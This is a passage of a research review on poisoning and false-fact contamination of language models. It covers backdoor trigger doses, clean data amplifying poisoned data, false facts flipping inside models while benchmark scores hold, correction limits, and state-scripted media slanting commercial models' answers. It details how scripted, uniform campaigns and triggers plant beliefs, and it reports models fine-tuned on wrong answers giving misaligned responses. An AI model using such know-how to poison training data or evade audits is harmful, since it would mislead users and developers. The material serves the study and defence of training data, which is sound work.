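Competition from accurate text probably explains much of the gap. A good backdoor trigger hardly ever occurs in ordinary text, so the model can learn what follows it only from the planted documents, and adding a billion clean pages does not contradict them. A false claim about a vaccine competes with every accurate statement about that vaccine, and each one makes the model a little less likely to repeat the claim. If so, the number of planted documents should be a good predictor of whether a backdoor works, while the share of statements about a fact that are false should be the useful predictor of whether the model gets that fact wrong.

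Some theory supports the first half of this account. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a single artificial neuron that learns from a mixture of clean and poisoned data. If the neuron cannot develop new features, the trigger strength required for a backdoor scales as the poisoned share to the power −1/2. If it can, the exponent is −1/4, because the poisoned examples create a feature that detects the trigger. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 then requires a trigger only 10 times as strong, rather than 100 times. This makes the result with 250 documents less surprising but does not fully explain it, because the required strength still rises as the share falls. A single neuron is also much simpler than a language model.

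The account also predicts that well-documented facts should be harder to overwrite than obscure ones. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Believe It or Not*, when they fine-tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on false facts of varying plausibility. They usually planted one fact at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents that supported it and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Plausible technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, generally held up when the researchers challenged them, but flagrant ones were fragile. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

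That is consistent with competition, but an implausible claim conflicts with much else the model has learned as well as with direct statements of the true fact. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two kinds of conflict. The team chose 40,000 documents to plant the fact thoroughly, so that number is not a minimum.

Krestnikov (2026) tested this more directly in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. Krestnikov then added up the probability that a model gave to the correct solution and to every error that could have been generated for the problem. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would put 50 percent of this total on the correct solution.

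When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters favored the correct solution 59.0 percent of the time, while smaller models showed no such preference. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the same model did so 48.8 percent of the time, or 49.3 percent when the two solutions were equally long. The model therefore had a modest preference for correct solutions over random errors, but generally not over consistent ones. One exception was a rule that altered only the first multiplication in a derivation, where the model favored the correct solution 55.6 percent of the time. Krestnikov has no full explanation for this.

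This supports the idea that the relative frequency of true and false statements affects which ones a model repeats. It also suggests that a given number of false documents does more damage when they all make the same claim, as in a scripted campaign, than when they contain unrelated mistakes. But the problems were synthetic, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. On the web, statements also differ in source, style and context. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models resolved conflicts between claims based partly on how often each appeared and partly on how trustworthy its source looked.

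Graf and colleagues' results fit less well. A corpus 11 times as large should contain about 11 times as much ordinary writing about Boeing and Airbus, yet a similar number of planted tokens had about the same effect. The larger model's greater capacity to learn may have made up for the dilution, or very little of the ordinary writing may have competed with the planted text. Most articles about Boeing do not compare it with Airbus on the point tested, and the question has no settled answer that many texts would repeat, as there is for the capital of France. A brand preference may therefore fall between a meaningless trigger and a well-documented fact in how much ordinary writing competes with the planted text.

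None of these experiments held the number of false documents constant while varying the number of true ones about the same fact in ordinary web text. Competition remains the most likely explanation for the gap, but it can't be established until someone runs that experiment at several model sizes.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean examples could strengthen poisoned ones that had little or no effect alone. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that a remedy gains power when diluted. The finding further complicates the simple view that clean data dilutes poisoned data.

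In the main experiment, researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German 72.0 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it did not. Training for the same number of steps on only Michael's lists had no effect, so the extra training steps did not explain the result.

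This depends on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another copy of itself through output unrelated to that trait. But Clarke and colleagues saw the same pattern without it. They trained models on 600 requests from Michael, each answered with an obsolete nineteenth-century name for a bird. Models trained only on these requests wrote in a nineteenth-century manner in at most 10 percent of their responses to Michael. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised the rate in Qwen3-8B to 71.9 percent.

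Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. Every one contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (Michael), so the model has no way to tell which of them goes with German, and it is easier for training to attach the trait to the task. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, leaving the trigger as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a regression model, where L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger does:

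L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated text to 1 for the same task. The constant a represents resistance to attaching the trait to the task, and c, which is much larger, represents resistance to attaching it to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 0.03 when there is no clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 0.76. Adding unrelated clean text, for which q is 0, leaves L at about 0.03 regardless of the amount. The team chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72 percent is not independent confirmation.

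The team removed the trigger names from all examples in nine versions of the German experiment, and the effect disappeared in every one. Clean data strengthened the poison only when some feature distinguished the poisoned prompts from the clean ones. This fits the competition account, in which clean text does not compete with a trigger, and adds that closely related clean text can help the model isolate the trigger. It gives no reason to think that accurate articles about a vaccine would strengthen a false claim about the same vaccine.

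The number of poisoned examples still mattered. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists alongside 100,000 clean ones to learn the behaviour. The same proportion of poisoned lists could teach the behaviour in a large training set and fail completely in a small one, which is further evidence that percentages alone are a poor measure of dose.

Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, and their finding applies to it only within limits. Models learn from examples in batches, and once a batch contained less than one poisoned example on average, adding more clean data weakened the effect again. Pretraining contamination is usually much rarer than that. Alber and colleagues used batches of about 1 million tokens, so at a dose of 0.001 percent, a poisoned 600-token article would appear in roughly one of every 57 batches.

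Even so, a developer who tests a suspicious collection of documents by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Clarke and colleagues also suggest that when a new model learns from several specialised ones, the subject area of one of them could act as a trigger, so the distinguishing feature need not be a secret word. A language or house style that runs through slanted text might conceivably do the same, although they did not test this.

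### What carries over to much larger models

The largest model in Graf and colleagues' experiment had 1.3 billion parameters, and many models in use are far larger. The amount of text needed to shift a preference in a larger model depends on whether the effect follows the share of the training data or the number of tokens. If the share matters, a dose of 0.001 percent of the Olmo 3 mix would take about 1.2 million short comments. If the number of tokens matters, the 520,000 tokens that shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model, or about 10,000 comments, might be enough. The existing runs don't rule out either estimate.

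The effect of instruction tuning is just as hard to project. Tuning removed more of the planted preference in larger models overall, but between 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters the remaining shift grew slightly at all three doses, from 1.5 to 2.3 points at the lowest. These changes are too small to establish a trend. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences remained after tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, though they used a higher total dose and different tuning data. Commercial developers also tune their models for much longer, on data they do not publish.

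Large models can also absorb false text. Slocum and colleagues planted false facts in a model with 70 billion parameters, but they used a concentrated dose after instruction tuning, with no corrective training afterwards. That is more like a developer updating a finished model on bad material than like stray false pages in a pretraining corpus. Timing may therefore matter as much as quantity. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examines how a model's grasp of facts shifts when false text is added during continual pretraining.

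It is also unclear how a shift in probability affects a model's answers. Graf and colleagues compared two completions, each favouring one brand. Their test would not register an answer that favours neither, such as a reply that both aircraft makers have good safety records. If an assistant answers that way, the planted preference might appear only when a user insists on a single recommendation, or not at all.

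Developers are best placed to find this out because they already pay for the large training runs. Zhang and colleagues suggested that developers insert harmless backdoors at several doses and measure which ones remain in the finished model, much as *Gaperon* did with its three Latin words. To test contamination that has no trigger, developers would instead have to plant harmless false statements on subjects where they know how much accurate text the corpus contains.

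## How facts change inside a model while its test scores hold

A model that has learned a fact from thousands of accurate pages can still lose it in a later round of training. Developers keep finished models up to date through continual pretraining, which trains them on newer text that may contradict what they already have right. In *Layer of Truth*, researchers at the National University of Singapore tracked this process through a series of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

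### Belief as a difference between two probabilities

Counting right and wrong answers would not tell the team how close a fact was to changing. They therefore compared the probabilities that a model gave to two rival answers, and called the difference the model's belief:

belief = log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

Suppose a model completing a sentence about the capital of France gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Marseille 0.02. Its belief is the natural logarithm of their ratio, 30, or about 3.4. If further training changes the probabilities to 0.20 and 0.40, belief drops to about −0.7, and the fact has flipped. The measure sums the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, which penalizes longer answers, but this matters little when tracking the same pair of answers over time.

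The team took 52 settled facts and paired each with a plausible wrong answer, such as that hockey is played with a ball instead of a puck. They trained open Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, only on passages about these facts. The passages imitated encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic writing. In different runs, 10, 50, 90 or 100 percent of the passages contained the wrong answer.

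When the false share was 10 percent, the models gave the planted answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. That rate rose to 27 to 33 percent when the false share was 50 percent, and to over 55 percent when it was 90 percent or more. The paper's abstract reports a rate of over 55 percent for all false shares from 50 percent up, but its detailed results do not support that. Answers that were neither correct nor planted stayed at roughly 25 to 35 percent throughout. The models mostly switched from the right answer to the planted one without becoming less certain, so a test for hesitation would miss the change.

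When true and false passages were equally common, at most a third of the answers were false, which suggests that the original training still influenced the answers. However, the runs were all about the same length, so a higher share of false passages also meant a larger number of them, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of share and number.

Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, although they must have appeared far more often in the original corpus. This does not fit well with the idea that accurate text protects well-documented facts. The common facts may have lost their advantage because the new training included no ordinary web text in which they would have kept appearing, but the team did not test this.

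### Sudden flips and a smooth total

The model's beliefs held for long stretches of training and then changed quickly. When every passage was false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 of roughly 12,000 training steps. The overall harm can still be gradual, because many sudden changes can add up to a smooth decline.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model knows 1,000 facts, and that each one flips all at once when the number of false passages about it reaches a threshold. The thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 500 passages and a standard deviation of 150. If false passages about every fact build up at the same rate, the errors grow like this:

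| False passages per fact | Facts that have flipped |
|---|---|
| 200 | 23 |
| 350 | 159 |
| 500 | 500 |
| 650 | 841 |
| 800 | 977 |

Going from 340 to 350 passages flips about 16 more of the 1,000 facts. Anyone who keeps asking about one of those 16 sees the answer change abruptly, but the overall error rate rises by only 1.6 percentage points.

The total changes smoothly only because the thresholds are spread out. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied facts with similar thresholds. They mixed invented biographies into web text, all in the same format and equally common. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30 percent of the training text, but it got 80 percent of the details right when they made up 40 percent. Facts on the web vary enormously in how often they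 appear, so their thresholds are probably far apart. But a scripted campaign that planted many similar claims in similar amounts might still change a model's answers on all of them at about the same time.

Counting answers can also make a change look more sudden than it is, because belief can fall a long way before it reaches zero and the answer changes. In one run by Tian and Rizoiu, two small models trained on 999 false sentences about capitals named no false capitals on 55 prompts. But the probability of the false answer's first token was 12.79 percent in one model, compared with 0.66 percent after truthful training, and 13.53 percent in the other, compared with 0.005 percent.

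### Late layers

A language model processes text in layers, each of which revises the numbers it receives from the layer before. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model has 36 layers. To find where the false answers took over, the Singapore team used the logit lens, which converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into token scores as if that layer were the last.

When at least half the passages were false, the preference for the planted answer appeared mainly in layers 25 to 36. Asked about the fastest animal, one contaminated model still favoured "cheetah" at layer 24, but "tiger" had overtaken it by about layer 28. Most cases were less clear. Averaged over all 52 questions, the middle layers had little preference either way, so the results don't show that the true fact is generally preserved in earlier layers.

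The team also copied the internal numbers of a clean checkpoint into a single layer of a contaminated one. This restored the right answer in up to 56.8 percent of cases and worked best in late layers. The advantage of late layers is partly unavoidable, since replacing the numbers at the last layer nearly substitutes the clean model's answer. The repair worked less well on facts that had flipped further, and it requires a clean copy of the model.

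### From a false fact to a wrong decision

People often ask a model for summaries and advice that depend on a fact, without asking about the fact itself. Tian and Rizoiu designed their capital-city game to test whether false training affects such uses. Each round has a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one planted in training. The model never sees the full board. It answers seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and a fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. Any two cities differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer cannot change the result. The planted city can beat the true one only if it fits at least three of the four answers that separate them, or two if it wins a tie-break.

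They trained eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on 1,000 false sentences per capital, and gave the matched controls 1,000 true ones. The direct probes compared the two cities as endings to simple phrases about the country's capital. Five of the models give a good idea of the range:

| Model | Planted city on direct probes | Planted city in the game, control → contaminated | Correct city in the game, control → contaminated |
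|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |

In direct probes, all eight models favoured the planted city 95.8 to 100 percent of the time, but the rate at which they chose it in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The game's error correction explains part of the gap. But even on a single question that separated the two cities, the smallest model favoured the planted side on only 42.4 percent of boards, compared with 27 to 29 percent for clean models.

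The wording of the training text may explain more of it. The false sentences followed only five templates, all of which stated the capital outright. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that a model trained on one repeated statement could recite a new fact but not necessarily apply it or combine it with others. Eight times as much training on the same statement did not help, but training on 24 varied examples narrowed the gap considerably. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that making a set of 40,000 false documents more diverse had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly increased its use of the false fact in indirect ones. A false claim on the web usually appears in many forms, so it could affect decisions more than the five templates did.

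A model can also pass a direct probe on a fact and still act on the false version when it makes a decision. At half the dose, the two smallest Qwen models still favoured the true capital on direct probes in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smaller model switched from the right city to the planted one, and 12 of the 18 on which the larger model did. Ordinary differences between two clean models produced only 3 such boards for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger, on average. In the smaller model, the true capital's lead in log probability on these facts had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 per token, so it had passed the probe only narrowly.

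A contaminated model's answer can depend on the form of the question. Tian and Rizoiu asked one such model which currency people use in the capital of France. It answered the euro when it gave only the currency, but when it had to name the capital first, it answered London and then the pound sterling. Only four prompts, all from the same model, met their strict conditions for this comparison, so the result shows that this can happen but not how often.

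### Why general benchmarks miss it

A general test has few questions about any one altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body, and the model then failed all 12 direct probes of the spleen's position. They also tested it on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Only six of those questions mention the spleen, so getting all six wrong would have lowered the score by just 0.04 percentage points. The contaminated model got all six right, including the two about location.

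The overall score of the model trained on the false location fell from 77.4 to 69.3 percent. A matched control trained on the correct location scored 69.6 percent, so almost all of the loss came from further training on a narrow subject. In a second pair, the model trained on true statements about Spain's capital scored 73.3 percent and the one trained on false statements scored 73.0 percent. Chance could explain the difference within each pair.

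In repeats of the Spain experiment with different random seeds, one control scored 61.1 percent, more than 10 points below its contaminated counterpart. Variation that large would make an effect of a few tenths of a point very hard to detect. The test format also mattered. When each question came with five worked examples, the contaminated Spain model scored 1.2 points below its control but the same as the original model, so a developer comparing it only with the previous version would have seen no change.

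A control also calls into question the claim in *Layer of Truth* that false content reduced a model's commonsense reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score on HellaSwag, a test of this ability, fell from 0.53 to between 0.37 and 0.41, but a model of the same size trained only on accurate passages lost about as much, 0.15 to 0.17, by the later checkpoints. The 7-billion-parameter model lost more, but the paper reports no clean control for it. Scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to detect common falsehoods, hardly changed for either model, but both had started at about 0.25 and had little room to fall.

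Other experiments fit this pattern, including the medical one by Alber and colleagues. In *PoisonForge* (2026), deliberately contaminating 1 percent of the instruction-tuning data changed scores on three general benchmarks by an average of 1.0 point, and scores rose slightly in 16 of the 36 comparisons. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports that Qwen3-8B models trained on a single false fact also lost much of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones, while their scores on MMLU and two other benchmarks stayed within the noise.

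Benchmark scores do fall when falsehood is widespread in the training data. *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (2024) reports that models' MMLU scores fell significantly as the proportion of corrupted answers in their instruction data increased, up to 100 percent. A stable score is therefore good evidence against corruption across many subjects, but almost no evidence that a model's facts about a particular drug or election are still correct.

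### A story that outlasts its number

Even a check for one specific falsehood can miss it if the details change. Tian and Rizoiu trained a small Qwen model on the Australian bushfire posts, which misreported legal action against 183 people as the arrest of 183 arsonists. The false passages made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They ran each kind of training three times and had every resulting model answer 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

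Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, 3 of 36 from those trained on the corrected posts, and 1 of 36 from those trained on neutral text. Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson, and answers to these contained 13 of the 15 claims. Across training runs on the false posts, the count ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers, while neither control exceeded 1 of 12 in any run.

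Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a search for the false number would have missed more than half of the false accounts. To find out which part of the passages led the model to make the claim, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording separately. Passages with the wording "arrests for arson" led to false assertions in 58 percent of answers when they gave the correct count of 24, and in 67 percent when they gave 183. Passages that described charges led to no false assertions with either number. Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but the effect of the wording appeared in all three training runs.

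Models trained on the corrected posts still gave a wrong number of people charged in 18 of 36 answers, about as often as models trained on the false posts. Models trained on neutral text did so in only two, largely because they seldom mentioned charges. A small model can evidently learn the right kind of event from accurate text without learning the right figure.

The models also gave the planted number, 183, less often as training continued, but decisions based on their replies did not become more accurate. When asked how many people police had charged with deliberately lighting fires, the models trained on false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and in 3 of 48 at the end. Tian and Rizoiu compared each reply with cut-offs of 50 and 100. The true figure, 24, is below both, but most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133, which is still above both. Overall,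 wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The false posts were not the only cause, since models trained on neutral text finished with 68 wrong outcomes.

### What correction repairs

Further training on unrelated clean text did not remove the planted capitals. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training contaminated models on geography that left out the affected countries, the number of answers beginning with a planted city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

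Training on the true capitals worked much better, at least for direct questions. Afterwards the models favoured the true capital in 96 to 100 percent of comparisons. Accuracy in the game depended on how the false sentences had entered the training text. In models that had seen them alongside true ones, accuracy fell from 88.8 to 82.7 percent, with no consistent difference from corrected controls. In models that had seen them in place of true ones, it fell to 10.8 percent, slightly worse than picking a city at random, while controls that received the same correction scored 88.4 percent.

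Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restored the fact but not the decisions that depend on it. But the same models had scored 81 to 94 percent in the game before correction, so most of their decisions had already been right. After correction, they picked the planted city on only 25 of 825 boards, and their yes-or-no answers were close to chance. The failure therefore looks more like a breakdown in answering this type of question than a hidden falsehood. Correction caused it only in models with a history of contamination, and nobody has explained why. The evidence comes from three runs of one 1.5-billion-parameter model. Tian and Rizoiu also tried other models and subjects, but even the clean versions played too poorly, either at the start or after further training, to provide a comparison.

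A successful correction can also leave a fact less secure than before. In the models that had seen true and false sentences together, the true capital's median lead after correction was between 4.5 and 5.1, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in the corrected controls. The two groups would score the same on a pass-or-fail probe, but it would probably take less false text to flip the first group again.

Accurate information in the prompt can help without retraining. When the prompt explained the police's legal categories, none of the bushfire models' 12 answers claimed arson arrests, although three still gave a wrong number of charges. Retrieval could provide such information if it found a reliable source, but it would not change the weights, so the false account could return whenever the system answered without looking anything up.

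### How firmly a false fact holds

Asking a model to reconsider a doubtful answer will not help much if the model uses a false fact the way it uses any other fact. Slocum and colleagues tested whether planted facts influenced other tasks, whether they withstood challenges, and whether the model's internal numbers for them resembled those for true statements. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and one task was to write code for a smart oven. The trained models generally used the planted facts in such tasks, except for the most flagrant falsehoods.

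The team told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense, but this only slightly reduced the rate of false answers. Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. In one case, Qwen3-32B's reasoning included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. In *Layer of Truth*, contaminated models also gave false explanations for their errors, such as that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons.

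Slocum and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to separate true from false statements using a model's internal numbers. Classifiers trained on general knowledge usually labelled the planted falsehoods true and the original facts false. Classifiers trained to recognise planted falsehoods caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones, which were invented accounts of recent events. Inspecting a model's internals may therefore miss the falsehoods that readers are least likely to question.

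Models learned these facts after training on about 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions made no clear difference compared with using invented names or no names. This casts some doubt on the earlier finding that models learn more readily from sources that look trustworthy. It also suggests that an anonymous post could do as much harm as an imitation of a respected journal if both end up in the training data.

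Some false training has side effects that could reveal it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. They then asked it unrelated questions and counted the answers that a grader judged misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what developers intend. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with more than 60 percent after training on the most absurd mistakes. General ability hardly declined. When the models wrote freely, they made the kind of errors they had learned, but in multiple-choice questions they still gave the true answers higher probabilities. A model could therefore pass a multiple-choice audit and still give users false answers.

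Villegas-Suarez and colleagues next changed one fact at a time, using 12 facts from recent news. They generated some training examples with a model told to assert the false claim, and others with a model given a coherent account of a world where the claim was true. Models trained on the second kind had a weaker internal preference for the truth, and they gave fewer misaligned answers for 11 of the 12 facts. A content filter flagged at most 2.2 percent of either kind of example.

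The experiments covered only question-and-answer fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to web pages in pretraining. People who post a false claim usually believe it, or write as if they do, so their text resembles the coherent accounts more than the bare assertions. If the result does apply to pretraining, then the more completely such text replaces a fact, the less the rest of the model's behaviour may change, which would make the contamination harder to notice.

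### Small models and concentrated doses

All these experiments used far more concentrated false text than a model would normally encounter on the web. In the capital-city runs with 1,000 false sentences per capital, false text made up about 35 percent of the training tokens, 35,000 times the 0.001 percent share in the medical experiment. The lowest dose in the bushfire study was 25 false passages, or 0.44 percent of tokens. At that dose, 6 of 12 answers contained claims of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 12 in each control, but this was a single run.

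Most of the experiments also included no instruction tuning after the false training. Tian and Rizoiu completed one run that mixed instruction examples into false training about Spain. The model still favoured Beijing as Spain's capital on all five direct probes, but it picked the right city on all 150 boards in the game. One run is too little evidence to be sure, but it suggests that instruction tuning might protect some decisions while leaving the false fact in place.

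The effect of model size is just as uncertain. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rise in planted choices shrank from 14.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 3.1 at 3 billion, but Slocum and colleagues found that planted facts held at least as firmly in larger models. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of the invented biographies when they made up 20 percent of its training text, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Larger models needed a smaller share to learn them. Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, which a small model does better to use on patterns common in the rest of its text. A developer who tests a suspect collection on a small model could therefore find no effect, then train a large model that learns the collection's false claims.

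## State-controlled media in training data and in the answers of deployed models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models that researchers contaminated themselves. In a May 2026 Nature paper, Waight and colleagues looked instead for slanted text that had already spread across the web and for traces of it in commercial models. Their six studies are the strongest evidence that diffuse contamination affects models in everyday use. Five are about China, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

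China is a good test case because some of its propaganda is traceable. Newspapers there print articles that the central government has scripted, and earlier research had identified 530,694 of these from 2012 to 2022. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine, and called the combined collection state-coordinated media. Such text can be one-sided without being false, so the studies measure how favourably a model describes a government rather than how many facts it gets wrong.

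### Government phrasing in an open corpus

The first study searched CulturaX, an open corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens drawn from Common Crawl. It compared the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX with the two collections and counted a match when enough five-word sequences overlapped. To check the cut-off, two research assistants read pairs of documents just above it. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs showed copying, from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

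The official text matched 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64 percent of the total. Documents about football or the weather matched at about that rate, while the rate for political keywords ranged from 3.28 to 24 percent. Most matching documents shared only some passages with the official text. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, and the ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. A developer who blocked every official domain would therefore have kept most of this text.

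A match shows shared wording, but it doesn't show that an official placed the text. Standard political phrases spread through the Chinese web without coordination, and a page that quoted a script to criticise it could also match. On the other hand, the two collections cover only a small part of what the state controls. Match rates were consistently higher when the team used 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of the main television news.

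Waight and colleagues report about 41 times as many matches to the state's text as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison counts the state's text anywhere on the web, but counts Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia's own pages and leaves out copies on other sites. When they searched for both in the same way, the ratio fell to about 12, a fairer figure that is still large.

### Phrases that commercial models can finish

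The second study ran memorisation tests on commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The team picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, and 1,000 typical of the other text. They prompted the models with the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the completion was near-exact.

The five models, from the GPT and Claude families, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary web phrases, which included disclaimers that many sites repeat almost word for word. In CulturaX, the continuations of the state phrases varied more than those of the ordinary phrases, so the state phrases were not simply easier to guess.

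The team chose the phrases most likely to be memorised, so these percentages do not estimate how much state media the models have memorised. Many of the phrases were slogans, such as a formula about the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Two Upholds", which a model could have learned from any of thousands of pages. The team therefore also tested the models on randomly chosen three-sentence passages from scripts that many newspapers had printed. The models could reproduce some of these too, which is better evidence that the articles themselves were in the training data.

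### Training a model on the scripts

In the third study, the team tested whether the text changes a model's answers, which its presence in a corpus does not show. They continued pretraining three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They trained the first copy on scripted articles and the second on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched by broad topic, year and length. They trained the third on general Chinese web pages, after removing anything that resembled state-coordinated text. All three then received the same instruction tuning, mostly in English.

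GPT-4o compared how favourable each copy's answers to 144 questions about China were with those of a model that had received only the instruction tuning. If the extra training had no effect, each copy's answer should have been more favourable about half the time. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the copy's answer was more favourable almost 80 percent of the time. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less.

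The models' answers to "Is China an autocracy?" are an example of such a shift. After 64,000 training examples, the copy trained on scripts answered no and called China a democratic country. The copy trained on unscripted news also answered no, but described the political system as a hybrid. The model without extra pretraining and the copy trained on general web pages both answered yes.

The training used at most 512 tokens from each example, so the 6,400 examples amount to no more than 3.3 million tokens, within the 1 to 5 million that Slocum and colleagues needed to plant a single false fact. But no commercial developer trains a model on a block of nothing but government scripts shortly before instruction tuning, and models tend to retain more of what they saw last. The effect also shrank when the team translated the tuning examples into Chinese, so later training in the affected language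 may offer some protection. The main result held with the newer Llama 3.1 8B.

Training on the scripts also shifted answers in other languages. The shift was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with simplified Chinese, and smaller in Korean. English answers shifted too, though less than Chinese ones.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

If commercial models have absorbed state-coordinated text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in both languages. They then translated each pair of answers into a single language to hide from the judges which answer was originally in Chinese.

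Nine research assistants, all fluent in Chinese, compared answers that GPT-3.5 had given in Chinese and in English. On questions about China, they chose the answer originally given in Chinese 75.3 percent of the time. On questions about other countries, they chose it 52.8 percent of the time, close to chance. That average combines questions on which most assistants preferred the Chinese answer with others on which most preferred the English one.

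Language models then judged the answers to a larger set of questions. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China in 68.8 percent of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84.0 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the wider gap, so greater capability evidently did not remove the slant. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain and the United States.

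Questions that researchers write may not resemble what people ask, so the fifth study used 822 real prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap appeared again with these real questions.

The team estimates that about 1.7 percent of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations concern Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these conversations, 29 users wanted information or an opinion, while 46 wanted the model to write something, often a school essay or a text for work. Any slant in those texts could reach readers who never used the chatbot. However, WildChat's users chose to take part, and some contributed many conversations, so the proportions may not hold for users in general.

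### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. The team chose 37 countries where at least 70 percent of the national language's speakers live, so that one government's media policy could plausibly affect much of the text in that language. They put about 134 questions per country to four commercial models, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

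The less free a country's press, the more favourable the national-language answers tended to be towards its government and institutions, compared with the English answers. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between languages, or the national-language ones were slightly more critical. The pattern held with five other measures of media freedom and censorship. It was much weaker for questions about individual leaders, especially in the Claude models, which the team attributes to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians.

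This is a correlation across a few dozen countries, as Waight and colleagues say. Countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways, including how much their citizens publish online and how well language models handle their languages.

### What else could cause the language gap

The Llama experiment is the only one in which the team changed a model's training data. Asking ChatGPT the same question in two languages shows that the language affects the answer, but not why. At least three things other than government scripts could explain the difference.

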